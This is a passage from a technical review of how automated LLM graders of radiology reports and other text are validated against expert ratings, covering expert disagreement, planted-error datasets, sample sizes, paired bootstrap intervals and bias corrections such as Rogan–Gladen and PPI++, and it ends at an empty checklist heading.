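*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) provides an even clearer case. Nine people rated 300 answers from a small, old language model on a scale from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, so a perfect grader could have reached a correlation of almost 1 with their average. Two small language models that can run on an ordinary computer reached only 0.275 and 0.340 as graders, and disagreement among the raters explains almost none of that shortfall.

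Such close agreement on a 100-point scale is unusual. The model that wrote the answers was weak, so many of them may have been obviously bad. The graders were also much less capable than today's best models, so their poor results are limited evidence about those models.

Both graders did better on factual questions, with correlations of 0.592 and 0.678, than on reasoning or writing, where neither exceeded 0.16. One grader gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. The more consistent grader agreed less with people, and its scores were on average 23 points too high. Repeated grading can reveal random errors, as it did with RadMatch, but not mistakes that a grader makes every time.

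### What carries over from radiology

The noise ceiling is calculated the same way for medical answers and general questions of fact, and errors in the reference answers have the same effect. When the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, just as an AI that detects an effusion is marked wrong when the radiologist's report omits it.

Experts can also disagree about what counts as a serious error when there are no images to interpret. Physicians who assign risk levels to a translation or a summary make the same choice as the ReXVal radiologists, so their agreement is likely to depend on how precisely the researchers define the levels.

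Ambiguous images are a problem more specific to radiology. People who disagree about whether a hospital note mentions a drug can usually settle it by rereading the note, but people who disagree about a faint shadow on an X-ray may still disagree after looking again. Results from text comparisons such as *Judge's Verdict* are therefore a poor guide to how well a grader could check a report against an image.

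But a text-only question can be just as hard to settle. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had the full text of every question but could not confirm hundreds of answers, some because experts disagreed and others because the question depended on unstated assumptions. For these questions, as for some X-rays, asking more experts may only give a better estimate of how divided they are.

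## When experts still disagree, what should a grader be checked against?

When experts still disagree, researchers can either give each item a single label or keep the full range of answers. The better choice depends on why the experts disagree.

### Error or information?

One view is that every item has a right answer and experts disagree because some of them miss it. Averaging or adjudication then brings the labels closer to that answer. This view fits fractures well. If two radiologists report a thin crack in a rib and a third does not, the third has probably overlooked it and will usually accept it once a colleague points it out, as radiologists usually did in the study by Duggan and colleagues. A label recording that one reader in three saw no fracture would reflect that reader's mistake rather than the patient's condition.

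The other position is that some disagreement carries information about the item. Suppose six of ten radiologists call faint lines in the lungs mild edema, while the other four, who have a higher threshold, call them normal. A majority vote records "edema", just as it would if all ten had agreed, so the label doesn't show that four of them would have accepted a report of "no edema".

Aroyo and Welty made this argument about human labeling in general in 2015. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, summarize it as the view that disagreement can reflect meaningful differences in interpretation rather than failures by the labelers. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) for the related point that people may agree less on difficult or ambiguous tasks and still produce meaningful labels.

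Lin and colleagues extend the argument to experts. They studied nine language-technology researchers and IT professionals who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. Each expert also described their scoring criteria. Lin and colleagues then adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert. For seven of the nine, adding the expert's stated criteria made the model's predictions less accurate, although some of the drops were small. They conclude that expert judgment is partly tacit and that no single stable standard may exist.

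This only weakly supports the second position in radiology. The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, and experts who scored inconsistently could have produced the same result. The market potential of a business idea is also a matter of opinion, unlike whether a lung has collapsed.

Experts may disagree about edema without any of them making an error. The patient either has excess fluid in the lungs or does not, but the X-ray may not contain enough information to tell, and no test can determine how much fluid deserves a mention in the report.

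*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons why a question may have no single correct answer. The question may be *ambiguous* because it comes with too little context, or *vague* because it relies on a poorly defined concept. For example, whether a missed small effusion matters is ambiguous if the reader doesn't know the patient just had heart surgery, while "mild edema" is vague. Researchers can reduce ambiguity by supplying the patient's history and vagueness by writing down a cutoff, so they should try both before concluding that experts will always disagree.

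*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) divides the variation in human ratings into three parts: real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of making people choose one answer when they consider several reasonable. Having experts rate the same cases again can help separate the first two. A radiologist who requires strong evidence before reporting edema should give much the same answers next month, while one who overlooked a fracture may well see it the second time. The separation is imperfect because radiologists also change their answers on cases close to their own cutoff.

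### Scoring against the range of answers

The most direct way to preserve expert disagreement is to score a grader against the share of experts who gave each answer. Suppose a candidate report leaves out mild edema, and six of ten radiologists call the omission clinically significant. Grader A gives a 0.6 probability that the omission is significant, and grader B gives 1.0. If the target is the majority's answer, counted as 1, the squared error is 0.16 for A and 0 for B. If the target is instead the radiologists' share of 0.6, the squared error is 0 for A and 0.16 for B, which reverses their ranking.

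This kind of scoring can show whether a grader recognizes which cases divide experts, but it requires many experts per case. If 60% of all radiologists would call an omission significant, three randomly chosen radiologists would be unanimous 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), making the case look settled. Even with ten radiologists, the share calling it significant would typically differ from the true 60% by about 15 percentage points.

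The method also treats experts' mistakes as differences of opinion. If four of ten radiologists overlook a fracture, a grader scores best by giving the fracture a probability of 0.6. That target is sensible when radiologists disagree about borderline edema, but it is a bad one when some of them have missed a broken rib.

The formula for comparing two distributions can also affect which grader looks best. One common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives different values depending on which distribution comes first. When Guerdan and colleagues used it to choose among five language models for rating toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best with one order and Mistral Small with the other.

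### Reporting results by level of agreement

Researchers can keep ordinary labels but report a grader's results separately for easy and disputed items. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this with MNLI, a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It used Krippendorff's alpha to compare the majority's answers with Claude 3 Sonnet's.

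| Items | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between the majority and the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems to do as well as a person, but it does noticeably worse on the items that everyone found clear. Elangovan and colleagues argue that disputed items create an illusion of human-level performance, and illustrate this with random labels. If two radiologists disagree on a yes-or-no question, a coin flip will always match one of them. On such cases, the coin agrees with each radiologist half the time, while the radiologists never agree with each other.

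The table exaggerates the contrast, though. Selecting the items on which all five people agreed guarantees an alpha of 1.00 between them, but a sixth person would sometimes have answered differently. On the disputed items, the comparison favors the model because it is compared with the majority, while the people are compared with one another. The model matched only 89% of the unanimous answers, which is a more useful figure. As with UPHELD's unanimous ratings, disagreement among the people who supplied the labels cannot explain those misses.

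In a radiology study, by contrast, most of GPT-4 Turbo's apparent mistakes were in cases where the radiologists themselves disagreed. Lyo, Mohan and colleagues (2024), in *From Revisions to Insights*, had the model find the differences between pairs of synthetic reports on brain and spine scans and rate the severity of each. Its severity ratings had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.66 against three radiologists' ratings, and 0.95 on the 57 differences that all three radiologists rated the same way. The radiologists were reviewing a list that the model had written, which may have raised their agreement with it.

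Testing a grader on cases where experts agree unanimously can reveal faults that are hidden in its overall agreement rate, but it doesn't measure how well the grader handles difficult cases. The results are also only as reliable as the consensus. If every reader of an X-ray misses the same tumor, the X-ray counts as an easy case even though the consensus is wrong.

### Allowing several acceptable answers

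A reader who considers two answers reasonable usually has to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting readers select every answer they find acceptable, and they call the selected answers a *response set*.

Suppose ten radiologists decide whether the omission of mild edema is significant. Three think it clearly is, three think it clearly isn't, and four consider either answer reasonable. If those four choose "not significant" when they have to pick, the vote is seven to three. With response sets, where each radiologist marks every answer they consider reasonable, seven accept "significant" and seven accept "not significant", so a grader could defensibly give either answer. Suppose that for another omission, seven radiologists firmly believe it is insignificant and three firmly disagree. The vote is again seven to three, but only three radiologists would accept "significant".

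Guerdan and colleagues prove that single answers can't distinguish such cases, even if readers never make mistakes. The simplest remedy is to add a third option for cases where both answers are reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a grader as three ratings per item without it.

The published version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Graders chosen by validating them against single answers performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

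Most existing datasets record only one answer from each person, so researchers have to guess which other answers that person would have accepted. In the test on toxic comments, Guerdan and colleagues assumed that a certain share of the people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best grader when they set that share at 20% or less, and Mistral Small was the best when they set it at 30% or 40%.

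Accepting more answers also makes the test easier. If readers consider both answers reasonable for 40% of items, random guessing will score about 70%, because it is right on all of those items and on about half of the rest. Response sets do not correct oversights, since a radiologist who hasn't noticed a fracture will not select "fracture present" as an acceptable answer.

### Could the grader replace one of the readers?

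Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a grader could take the place of one reader. It needs at least three readers, and 50 to 100 items are often enough. With readers A, B and C, it works as follows:

1. Leave out reader A. For each report, check whether A's answer or the grader's is closer to the answers of B and C.
2. Calculate the share of reports on which the grader does at least as well as A, and the share on which A does at least as well as the grader. Ties count toward both.
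3. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than A's share minus a margin, which allows for the lower cost of using a program.
4. Repeat the comparison without B and then without C, correcting for the number of tests. The grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of the readers.

Suppose the grader is closer to B and C on 15 of 100 reports, A is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. The grader is then at least as close as A on 80% of reports, and A is at least as close as the grader on 85%. With a margin of 20 percentage points, the grader has to beat 65%, which it does by a statistically significant amount. With no margin, it would have to beat 85% and would fail. A grader can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the readers it would replace.

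Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 20 points for experts, 15 for other trained people and 10 for crowd workers, partly because experts cost more. A grader is therefore allowed to fall furthest short of the most skilled readers. That might be reasonable for a research team with little money, but it is harder to justify for a safety check on medical reports.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six language models passed with some form of prompt. The results depended on the question. When the models rated photographs of skin lesions, all passed on features involving color, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

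The test can be too easy to pass when errors are rare. In one set of text summaries, 89% of the ratings for factual consistency were the top score of 5. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a program that always answered 5 would pass, because it would tie with the readers so often. They offer a version that gives more weight to rare labels, which is the better choice for checking reports that contain few errors.

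The original test also requires the same people to label many of the same items. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement. Their version repeatedly draws three human answers per item, replaces one with the model's answer and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. For example, if people have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed group's must be above 0.56, with allowance for chance.

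Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when each used its best prompt. One dataset, of small photographs, had known correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

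When human raters barely agree with each other, a grader's passing a check against their ratings means little. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when the human raters' alpha, a measure of their agreement, was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. The radiologists in the study by Phadke and colleagues fell below that minimum, with an alpha of 0.03 when rating the correctness of report summaries.

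Both versions treat the readers' judgments as the standard. Calderon and colleagues show that the best possible grader under their test always gives the readers' majority answer or, for numerical ratings, their average. If all three radiologists overlook an error and the grader marks it, the mark counts against the grader.

### Recognizing a grader that is better than the experts

According to Calderon and colleagues, researchers who want to show that a model outperforms people need correct answers from another source, and they should drop the margin and compare the model with each person separately. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

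#### Planted errors

A grader can be checked against reports in which researchers have planted known errors. For *ReXErr-v1* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR to include errors from 12 categories, such as a changed location, a false negation or an invented medical device. The researchers selected three errors for each report: one that added false or repeated content, one that altered an existing detail, and one language error, such as a typo.

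A grader can then compare the altered report with the original. If it marks a planted swap of left and right, the mark is correct even if every radiologist misses the swap. Marks on unaltered sentences are false alarms. Radiologists can do the same task and be scored against the same known answers. Even the trained readers in Wang and colleagues' study missed or misclassified many known errors, so a program could do much better than they did.

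However, planted errors are artificial. A clinician who reviewed 100 of the altered reports judged that 17 contained implausible errors. GPT-4o did not always insert every error it was supposed to, and another language model labeled the individual sentences, so the answer key contains mistakes. The errors were also planted in reports written by people, and AI drafts may contain other kinds of errors. None of the 12 categories covers simple omissions, which graders often miss. Rao and colleagues advise against using the dataset as the only test of a system.

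Planted errors also cannot show which errors matter, because radiologists may disagree with the researchers about what is significant, as happened with Corbière and colleagues' CT reports.

#### Reviewing the extra marks

Real reports have no answer key, so researchers have to examine the cases where the grader and the panel differ. Lyo and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-4 on 50 pairs of reports from ReXVal, and it identified significantly more discrepancies than the radiologists had. The two sets of counts correlated at 0.59. If the radiologists' counts are correct, GPT-4's extra discrepancies are false alarms.

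But Lyo and colleagues compared only the counts on ReXVal, and nobody checked GPT-4's extra marks. On their 50 pairs of synthetic reports, GPT-4 also found more discrepancies than the radiologists did, averaging 2.98 per pair against their 2.43. This time, three radiologists reviewed GPT-4's 149 marks and rejected an average of 3.3, or about 2%. Two rejected one each, and the third rejected eight but had misunderstood the instructions for the earlier cases.

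Lyo and colleagues attribute the extra marks mainly to how GPT-4 divided up a finding, so they were not necessarily errors that the radiologists had missed. Where a radiologist would count a missed stroke as one discrepancy, GPT-4 might list the stroke, the swelling around it, the changed conclusion and the new recommendation separately. The radiologists had instructions not to reject redundant marks or differences in wording, and GPT-4 classed 22 of the 149 discrepancies as purely stylistic, a category that ReXVal does not have.

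An extra mark can therefore be a real error that the panel missed, a second count of the same error, a harmless difference or a false alarm. Only a missed error is evidence that the grader is better than the panel. The results on synthetic reports suggest that few of GPT-4's extra marks on ReXVal were false alarms, but they cannot prove it because those reports differ in kind from ReXVal's.

A fair review would hide where each mark came from. Researchers could collect the marks that only the grader or only the panel made, rewrite them in the same style, and give them in random order to new radiologists. Suppose these reviewers uphold 45 of 60 marks from the grader and 20 of 40 from the panel. The grader would then have found more real errors that the panel missed than the reverse, and a smaller share of its disputed marks would be wrong. ReXVal's labels are not enough for this review because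 they are only counts.

Hiding a mark's source makes reviewers less tempted to defer to the machine, but they may still accept a mark because its detailed explanation sounds authoritative. Researchers can measure this by mixing in some marks they know to be right and some they know to be wrong, then using the approval rate for each to correct for lenient checking. If reviewers accept 75% of the grader's marks, 95% of the known right marks and 40% of the known wrong ones, the estimated share of the grader's marks that are correct falls from 75% to 64%. This assumes that the grader's wrong marks are about as convincing as the planted ones.

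The reviewers should also see some cases where the grader and panel agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. If reviewers disagree about significance, they need a written definition, or the review will just add another set of personal cutoffs.

#### Later scans, pathology and outcomes

Evidence from outside the report can show that a program was right when a whole panel was wrong, as laboratory tests did for the AI in the study by Huh and colleagues. Such evidence is most useful for graders that examine the image, such as RadRef.

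If RadRef penalizes a report for omitting an effusion that the radiologists don't see, a CT scan from the same day can show whether the effusion was there. If a grader only compares a report with a reference report, the scan mainly tests whether the reference was correct.

Few findings and few patients have suitable follow-up. Doctors confirm a suspected cancer with a tissue sample, but they rarely order a test to confirm a slightly enlarged heart. Timing also matters, because an effusion on a CT scan a week after the X-ray may have developed in between.

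The patients who get follow-up are also not a random sample. If doctors order a CT scan mainly when the X-ray report describes something suspicious, they will seldom check the X-rays that radiologists called normal, where a better grader would find what the radiologists missed. The Seoul study by Lim and colleagues avoided this problem by including only patients who had both an X-ray and a CT scan on the same day, but emergency patients who need a CT scan are likely to be sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray.

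## When does a small gain in a score mean anything?

Researchers use small differences in scores to support two kinds of claim. In a *grader comparison*, they conclude that one grader agrees with experts more than another does. In a *model comparison*, they use a single grader to score reports from two AI models and conclude that one model is more factual than the other. A model comparison doesn't check the grader against experts, so any mistake the grader makes more often with one model than with the other biases the result.

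Either result could have come out differently for several reasons:

| Source of variation | Effect on a grader comparison | Effect on a model comparison | Does the usual interval include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Other reports might suit the other grader | Other patients might suit the other model | Yes |
| Readers | Other radiologists would mark different errors | Other radiologists would write different reference reports | Rarely |
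| Repeated runs | A grader may score the same report differently next time | So may the grader here, and the model may also write a different report | Rarely |
| Reference errors | A grader can lose points for being right | A model can gain points by sharing the mistake | No |

Researchers usually calculate a confidence interval by estimating how much the result would change with a different sample of cases, while keeping the readers' marks and the grader's scores fixed.

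Changing the human expert can reverse which automated grader scores higher. When Schwartz and colleagues tested graders on omissions, CheXbert ordered pairs of reports the same way as one radiologist 64.2% of the time, compared with 60.6% for RadFact. With the other radiologist, RadFact led by 57.0% to 51.6%. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that p-values rose once the analysis accounted for differences between raters, so a result that is barely significant without this adjustment may not be significant with it. Researchers can adjust for these differences only if a dataset records who gave each rating, and many public datasets don't.

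Repeated runs matter most for graders whose answers are partly random. When Huang and colleagues ran RadMatch repeatedly, its correlation with the experts had a standard deviation of 0.036. With that much variation, a difference of 0.05 between single runs of two graders could easily be due to chance. With the randomness turned off, the standard deviation fell to 0.010.

Adding cases does not help with reference errors. It makes the interval narrower without moving it any closer to the truth.

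### How many cases does a two-point gain take?

Suppose two graders pass or fail each report. Grader A is right on 95% of reports and grader B on 97%, and they give different answers on 6%. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one grader is right whenever they differ. So B alone is right on 4% of reports, and A alone on 2%. We can't use the other 94% to tell which grader is better.

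Now suppose that researchers don't know the right answers and instead check the graders against one reader per report, who is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the graders'. The reader sides with B on 3.8% of reports (90% of the 4%, plus 10% of the 2%) and with A on 2.2%. The measured gain is 1.6 percentage points instead of 2, which matches the formula for apparent accuracy.

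The number of reports needed to detect the gain is approximately

n = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²))² / d²

where D is the share of reports on which the graders differ (0.06) and d is the measured gain. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means that four out of five studies of this size would find a significant difference.

| Labels | Measured gain | Reports needed | Readings needed |
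|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.0 points | 1,180 | – |
| Majority of three readers | 1.9 points | 1,320 | 3,960 |
| One reader | 1.6 points | 1,840 | 1,840 |

Even with perfect labels, a small study could not reliably show which of these graders is better. On a test set of 200 reports, the size of ReXVal, they would differ on about 12. The expected split is eight to four in favor of B, but two equally good graders would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time.

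### More readers or more cases?

In the table, a majority vote reduces the number of reports by more than a quarter but more than doubles the number of readings. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that this is typical. With a large enough fixed budget of yes-or-no labels, researchers are most likely to identify the better of two programs if they label as many cases as possible, once each. A search of nearly five billion combinations of settings suggests the same is true of small budgets.

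With three readers, a small gain is easier to detect if each reader grades different cases than if all three grade the same cases and the majority decides. Grading three times as many cases makes a given gain stand out from chance about 1.73 times as clearly (the square root of 3). Compared with using one reader per case, a majority of three makes the measured gain at most 1.5 times as large, and only 1.18 times as large when readers are 90% accurate.

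Using a third reader only when the first two disagree would cut the readings in the example from 3,960 to about 2,880, which is still far more than 1,840.

Dorner and Hardt list expensive cases as an exception. In the example, using three readers per case becomes cheaper once obtaining a case costs more than about four readings. This could easily happen if each case needs a CT scan or a tissue sample to confirm the diagnosis.

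Researchers can also avoid most of the reading by showing readers only the cases on which the two graders differ. One reader per case would then take about 110 readings, and three readers per case about 240. Three readers are then the better choice if a case costs more than about a quarter as much as a reading. However, researchers can't use these labels to measure either grader's overall accuracy, and the labels may be of little use for testing a third grader.

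*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating many documents once each ranked systems more consistently than rating half as many twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item sometimes gave the most reproducible results. The best choice probably depends on what researchers want to measure. One rating per item is enough to show which program is right more often, but not how much people disagree about that item.

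Even if each report is read only once, the study should use more than one reader. If the same radiologist reads all 1,840 reports, that person's habits affect every label. Dividing the reports among many radiologists lets some of those habits cancel out, and assigning a small share of the reports to two readers each lets researchers measure agreement.

### Errors that favor one side

Random mistakes by readers make a gain look smaller, but they don't change which grader is expected to win. Mistakes that favor one grader can. Dorner and Hardt give a general formula, which for this example becomes

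measured gain = (2b − 1) × 4 points − (2a − 1) × 2 points

where b is the readers' accuracy on the reports that only B judges correctly, and a is their accuracy on the reports that only A judges correctly. If both are 90%, the gain is the 1.6 points calculated above.

Suppose, however, that B is better because it notices subtle omissions, which readers also tend to miss. If the readers are right on only 60% of those reports, the measured gain is 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 points, and the worse grader appears better. Using the majority verdict of three readers only changes the result to −0.7 points. A larger study would be more likely to pick the wrong grader.

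Researchers could not detect the problem from the scores alone. They would have to examine the cases where the graders differ or use evidence from outside the report.

### Comparing two graders on the same cases

The standard way to calculate an interval for the difference between two graders is the *paired bootstrap*:

1. Draw studies at random from the dataset until the sample is as large as the original. Return each study after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
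2. For each study drawn, keep all its candidate reports, the experts' marks and both graders' scores.
3. Calculate each grader's agreement with the experts on this sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this one or two thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Pairing the two graders' scores on each case removes much of the variation that comes from some cases being harder than others. Sampling whole studies rather than individual reports is necessary because several reports on the same X-ray are not independent evidence.

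Two scores can differ reliably even when their separate intervals overlap, although readers often assume otherwise. Huang and colleagues compared Jev with an open language model that judged the same findings and combined its answers with the same formula. On the 624 RadEval reports, Jev's tau was 0.398 (interval 0.339 to 0.455) and the other model's was 0.323 (0.260 to 0.381). These intervals overlap, but the paired difference is 0.075, with an interval of 0.043 to 0.106 that excludes zero.

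The comparison with GREEN is less certain. On the 100 reports in RadEvalX, Jev's tau with the total number of errors was 0.125 higher than GREEN's, with an interval of −0.006 to 0.256. The data are compatible with anything from no advantage to a very large one, so they don't establish either that Jev is better or that the two graders are equally good.

Jev scored 0.145 lower than RadMatch on clinically significant errors in the same reports, with an interval of −0.294 to −0.004. This result is statistically significant and the comparison with GREEN is not, but the evidence is about equally strong in both cases. Changing a handful of reports could have made the first interval include zero or the second exclude it.

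Even a large difference can be uncertain when the test set is small. Schwartz and colleagues compared reports on the same X-ray in ReXVal, counting ties as half correct, and found that CRIMSON agreed with the radiologists 8.3 percentage points more often than RadRef did. With only 50 X-rays, the interval for that difference ran from −1.4 to 17.3 points, which includes zero.

Neither paper adjusts its intervals for the number of comparisons. In 20 comparisons between equally good graders, about one interval should exclude zero by chance. Trying many versions of one grader creates the same problem. Huang and colleagues tested nine ways of weighting Jev's answers on RadEvalX, and one raised its tau by 0.053 (0.005 to 0.104). They treated this result as exploratory and kept the original weights, which was sensible because they had found the better weights using the same labels they would have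 used to test them.

A grader's agreement with experts can also rise without any improvement in its judgments. On 200 RadEval reports, a longer version of Jev reached a tau of 0.320 when Huang and colleagues added up the discrepancies it found, but 0.111 when they converted the same judgments into a proportion of each report's findings. As with GREEN, a count matched the experts' error counts better than a proportion did.

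Researchers have little excuse for leaving out these calculations, since Xu and colleagues built bootstrap and permutation tests into RadEval. A permutation test randomly swaps two systems' scores case by case to measure how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large as the observed one.

### Correcting a grader's verdict on two models

In a model comparison, the raw result is the share of each model's reports that the grader passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose correcting it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

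true share correct = (share passed − f) / (s − f)

Here, s is the share of correct reports that the grader passes, and f is the share of faulty reports that it passes. Researchers estimate both from reports that people have also labeled.

Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct reports and 30% of faulty ones. If 70% of a model's reports are correct, the grader passes 72% of the model's reports (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3). The formula recovers the true figure, since (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.70. With this grader, a real improvement of 10 percentage points would raise the raw score by only 6.

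The correction adds its own uncertainty. With human labels for 100 correct and 100 faulty reports, the corrected score would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, even if the grader scored an unlimited number of reports. The margin widens as s and f get closer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes the case where they are equal, because the formula would then divide by zero.

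*Prediction-powered inference* instead uses the human labels to estimate the grader's average error on a particular model's reports. Suppose the grader passes 72% of 10,000 reports. On a random 200 of them, the grader passes 74% and people pass 71%. The grader's pass rate on that sample is 3 points too high, so subtracting 3 points from 72% gives a corrected estimate of 69%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the grader less weight when its grades correlate poorly with the human labels. If the grader is useless, PPI++ returns the average of the human labels.

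Prediction-powered inference needs the labeled reports to be representative of the reports the grader is scoring. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the labeled set has a different share of faulty reports, as Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations, but only if s and f are the same in both sets.

Measuring s and f once and using them for every model saves a lot of labeling, but the grader may miss more of one model's mistakes than another's. Suppose two models are both right 70% of the time, but model B writes so fluently that the grader passes 40% of its faulty reports instead of 30%. B's raw score is then 75%, compared with 72% for A. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens this false lead from 3 points to 5.

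*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a much worse example from the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a general test of AI models. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table shows the gap implied by the answers of one grader, Mistral Large.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
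| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw score ranked the worse model higher, and the correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that false lead. The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38). PPI++ ranked the better model higher but overestimated its lead.

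Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model, with an interval for the difference between models. This would have given a clear warning in biology but not in math, where the interval included zero. The models were almost equally accurate in math, yet the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Sometimes it is better not to use the grader at all. Lee and colleagues' results imply that a grader equally accurate on correct and faulty answers must be right more than about 85% of the time for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to be more precise than the average of the human labels. None of the seven graders they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another test of AI answers.

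All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues say they assume people either agree or have resolved their disagreements. Even a perfect correction estimates only how many reports the readers would pass, so the readers' own mistakes remain in the result.

### Detectable is not the same as important

With enough cases, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Huang and colleagues tested Jev and the open language model on 19,513 sentences from ReXErr, some of which contained planted errors. The open model's AUC was 0.007 higher across all kinds of error, but Jev's was 0.007 higher when the researchers left out typos, repetition and similar language errors. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither would matter much in practice.

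Machine translation researchers have found a more useful way to interpret small differences in scores. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) studied how large a gain had to be before people would also prefer the new system. They used human ratings of 6,530 pairs of translation systems. For each size of score difference, they took the 300 pairs with the closest differences and counted how often people and the automated score favored the same system. The next table gives their estimates for BLEU and for CometKiwi, a trained program that scores translations without a reference translation.

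| How often people favored the same system | BLEU difference | CometKiwi difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| 90% | Never reached | 0.85 |

A one-point gain means little on BLEU but a great deal on CometKiwi. Adding sentences to the test left the average difference between two systems roughly constant but kept lowering the p-value, so a tiny gain could become statistically significant without becoming more noticeable.

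The meaning of a gain also depended on which systems the researchers compared. People agreed with a 2-point BLEU gain about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time, little better than chance, when different teams had built the two systems. A score can therefore be good enough for tracking a developer's own progress but a poor guide to whether its model beats a competitor's.

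Kocmi and colleagues warn that their thresholds are rough. On a second collection of translations, some scores were more reliable than expected and others were less reliable. The human ratings also contain errors, and few of the systems were large language models.

Nobody appears to have produced a table like this for radiology. ReXVal's 300 pairs of reports on the same X-ray are only enough to fill one of the groups Kocmi and colleagues used, and they compare single reports rather than whole systems. The usual figures for agreement with radiologists, such as GREEN's 74% on these pairs, combine large and small score differences, so they don't show whether a radiologist would notice a gain of 0.02.

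Scores for radiologists' own reports give a rough scale for judging gains. On 500 chest X-rays, the average RadRef score was 0.055 for the radiologists' reports, 0.036 for LLaVA-Rad's and 0.032 for MAIRA-2's. A gain of 0.01 would cover about half the distance between LLaVA-Rad and the radiologists, while the difference of 0.004 between the two models looks small. But this scale is reliable only if RadRef is, and 23% of the radiologists' reports scored below a blank one.

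### Which errors changed?

A model can make fewer errors than another and still be more dangerous. Suppose model A makes 300 minor and 20 critical errors in 1,000 reports, while model B makes 240 minor and 30 critical ones. B makes 16% fewer errors overall but 50% more critical ones. If a minor error counts a quarter as much as a critical one, B is slightly better, with a weighted total of 90 against A's 95, but if it counts a tenth as much, A is better, with 50 against B's 54.

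Severity weights like CRIMSON's make this choice explicit, but radiologists could reasonably disagree about the weights, so it is safer to report critical errors separately as well. Critical errors are rare, so detecting a change in their rate takes a large study. If no report had more than one critical error and the two models' critical errors were unrelated, researchers would need about 3,800 X-rays to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 3%.

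A model can also raise its score by learning how the reference reports are written. Suppose a hospital's reports always list the same five normal findings, and one patient's reference report adds a small effusion. A model that mentions two of the normal findings and misses the effusion gets a GREEN score of 2/3, or 0.67, if the missed effusion counts as the only significant error. After training on the hospital's reports, the model lists all five normal findings but still misses the effusion. Its score rises to 5/6, or 0.83, although it is no better at finding disease.

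Kocmi and colleagues warn that developers who use an automated score to train a translation system shouldn't evaluate the system with the same score, and that a grader built on the same language model as the system may favor the system's output.

Researchers can check in three ways whether a small gain came from style. They can rewrite both models' reports in one fixed format, without changing the findings, and score them again. They can use reference reports from another hospital with different reporting habits. They can also ask radiologists to compare a sample of the reports with the images, without telling them which model wrote which. If the gain disappears in all three tests, it probably came from style.

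### A checklist for reading a claimed gain

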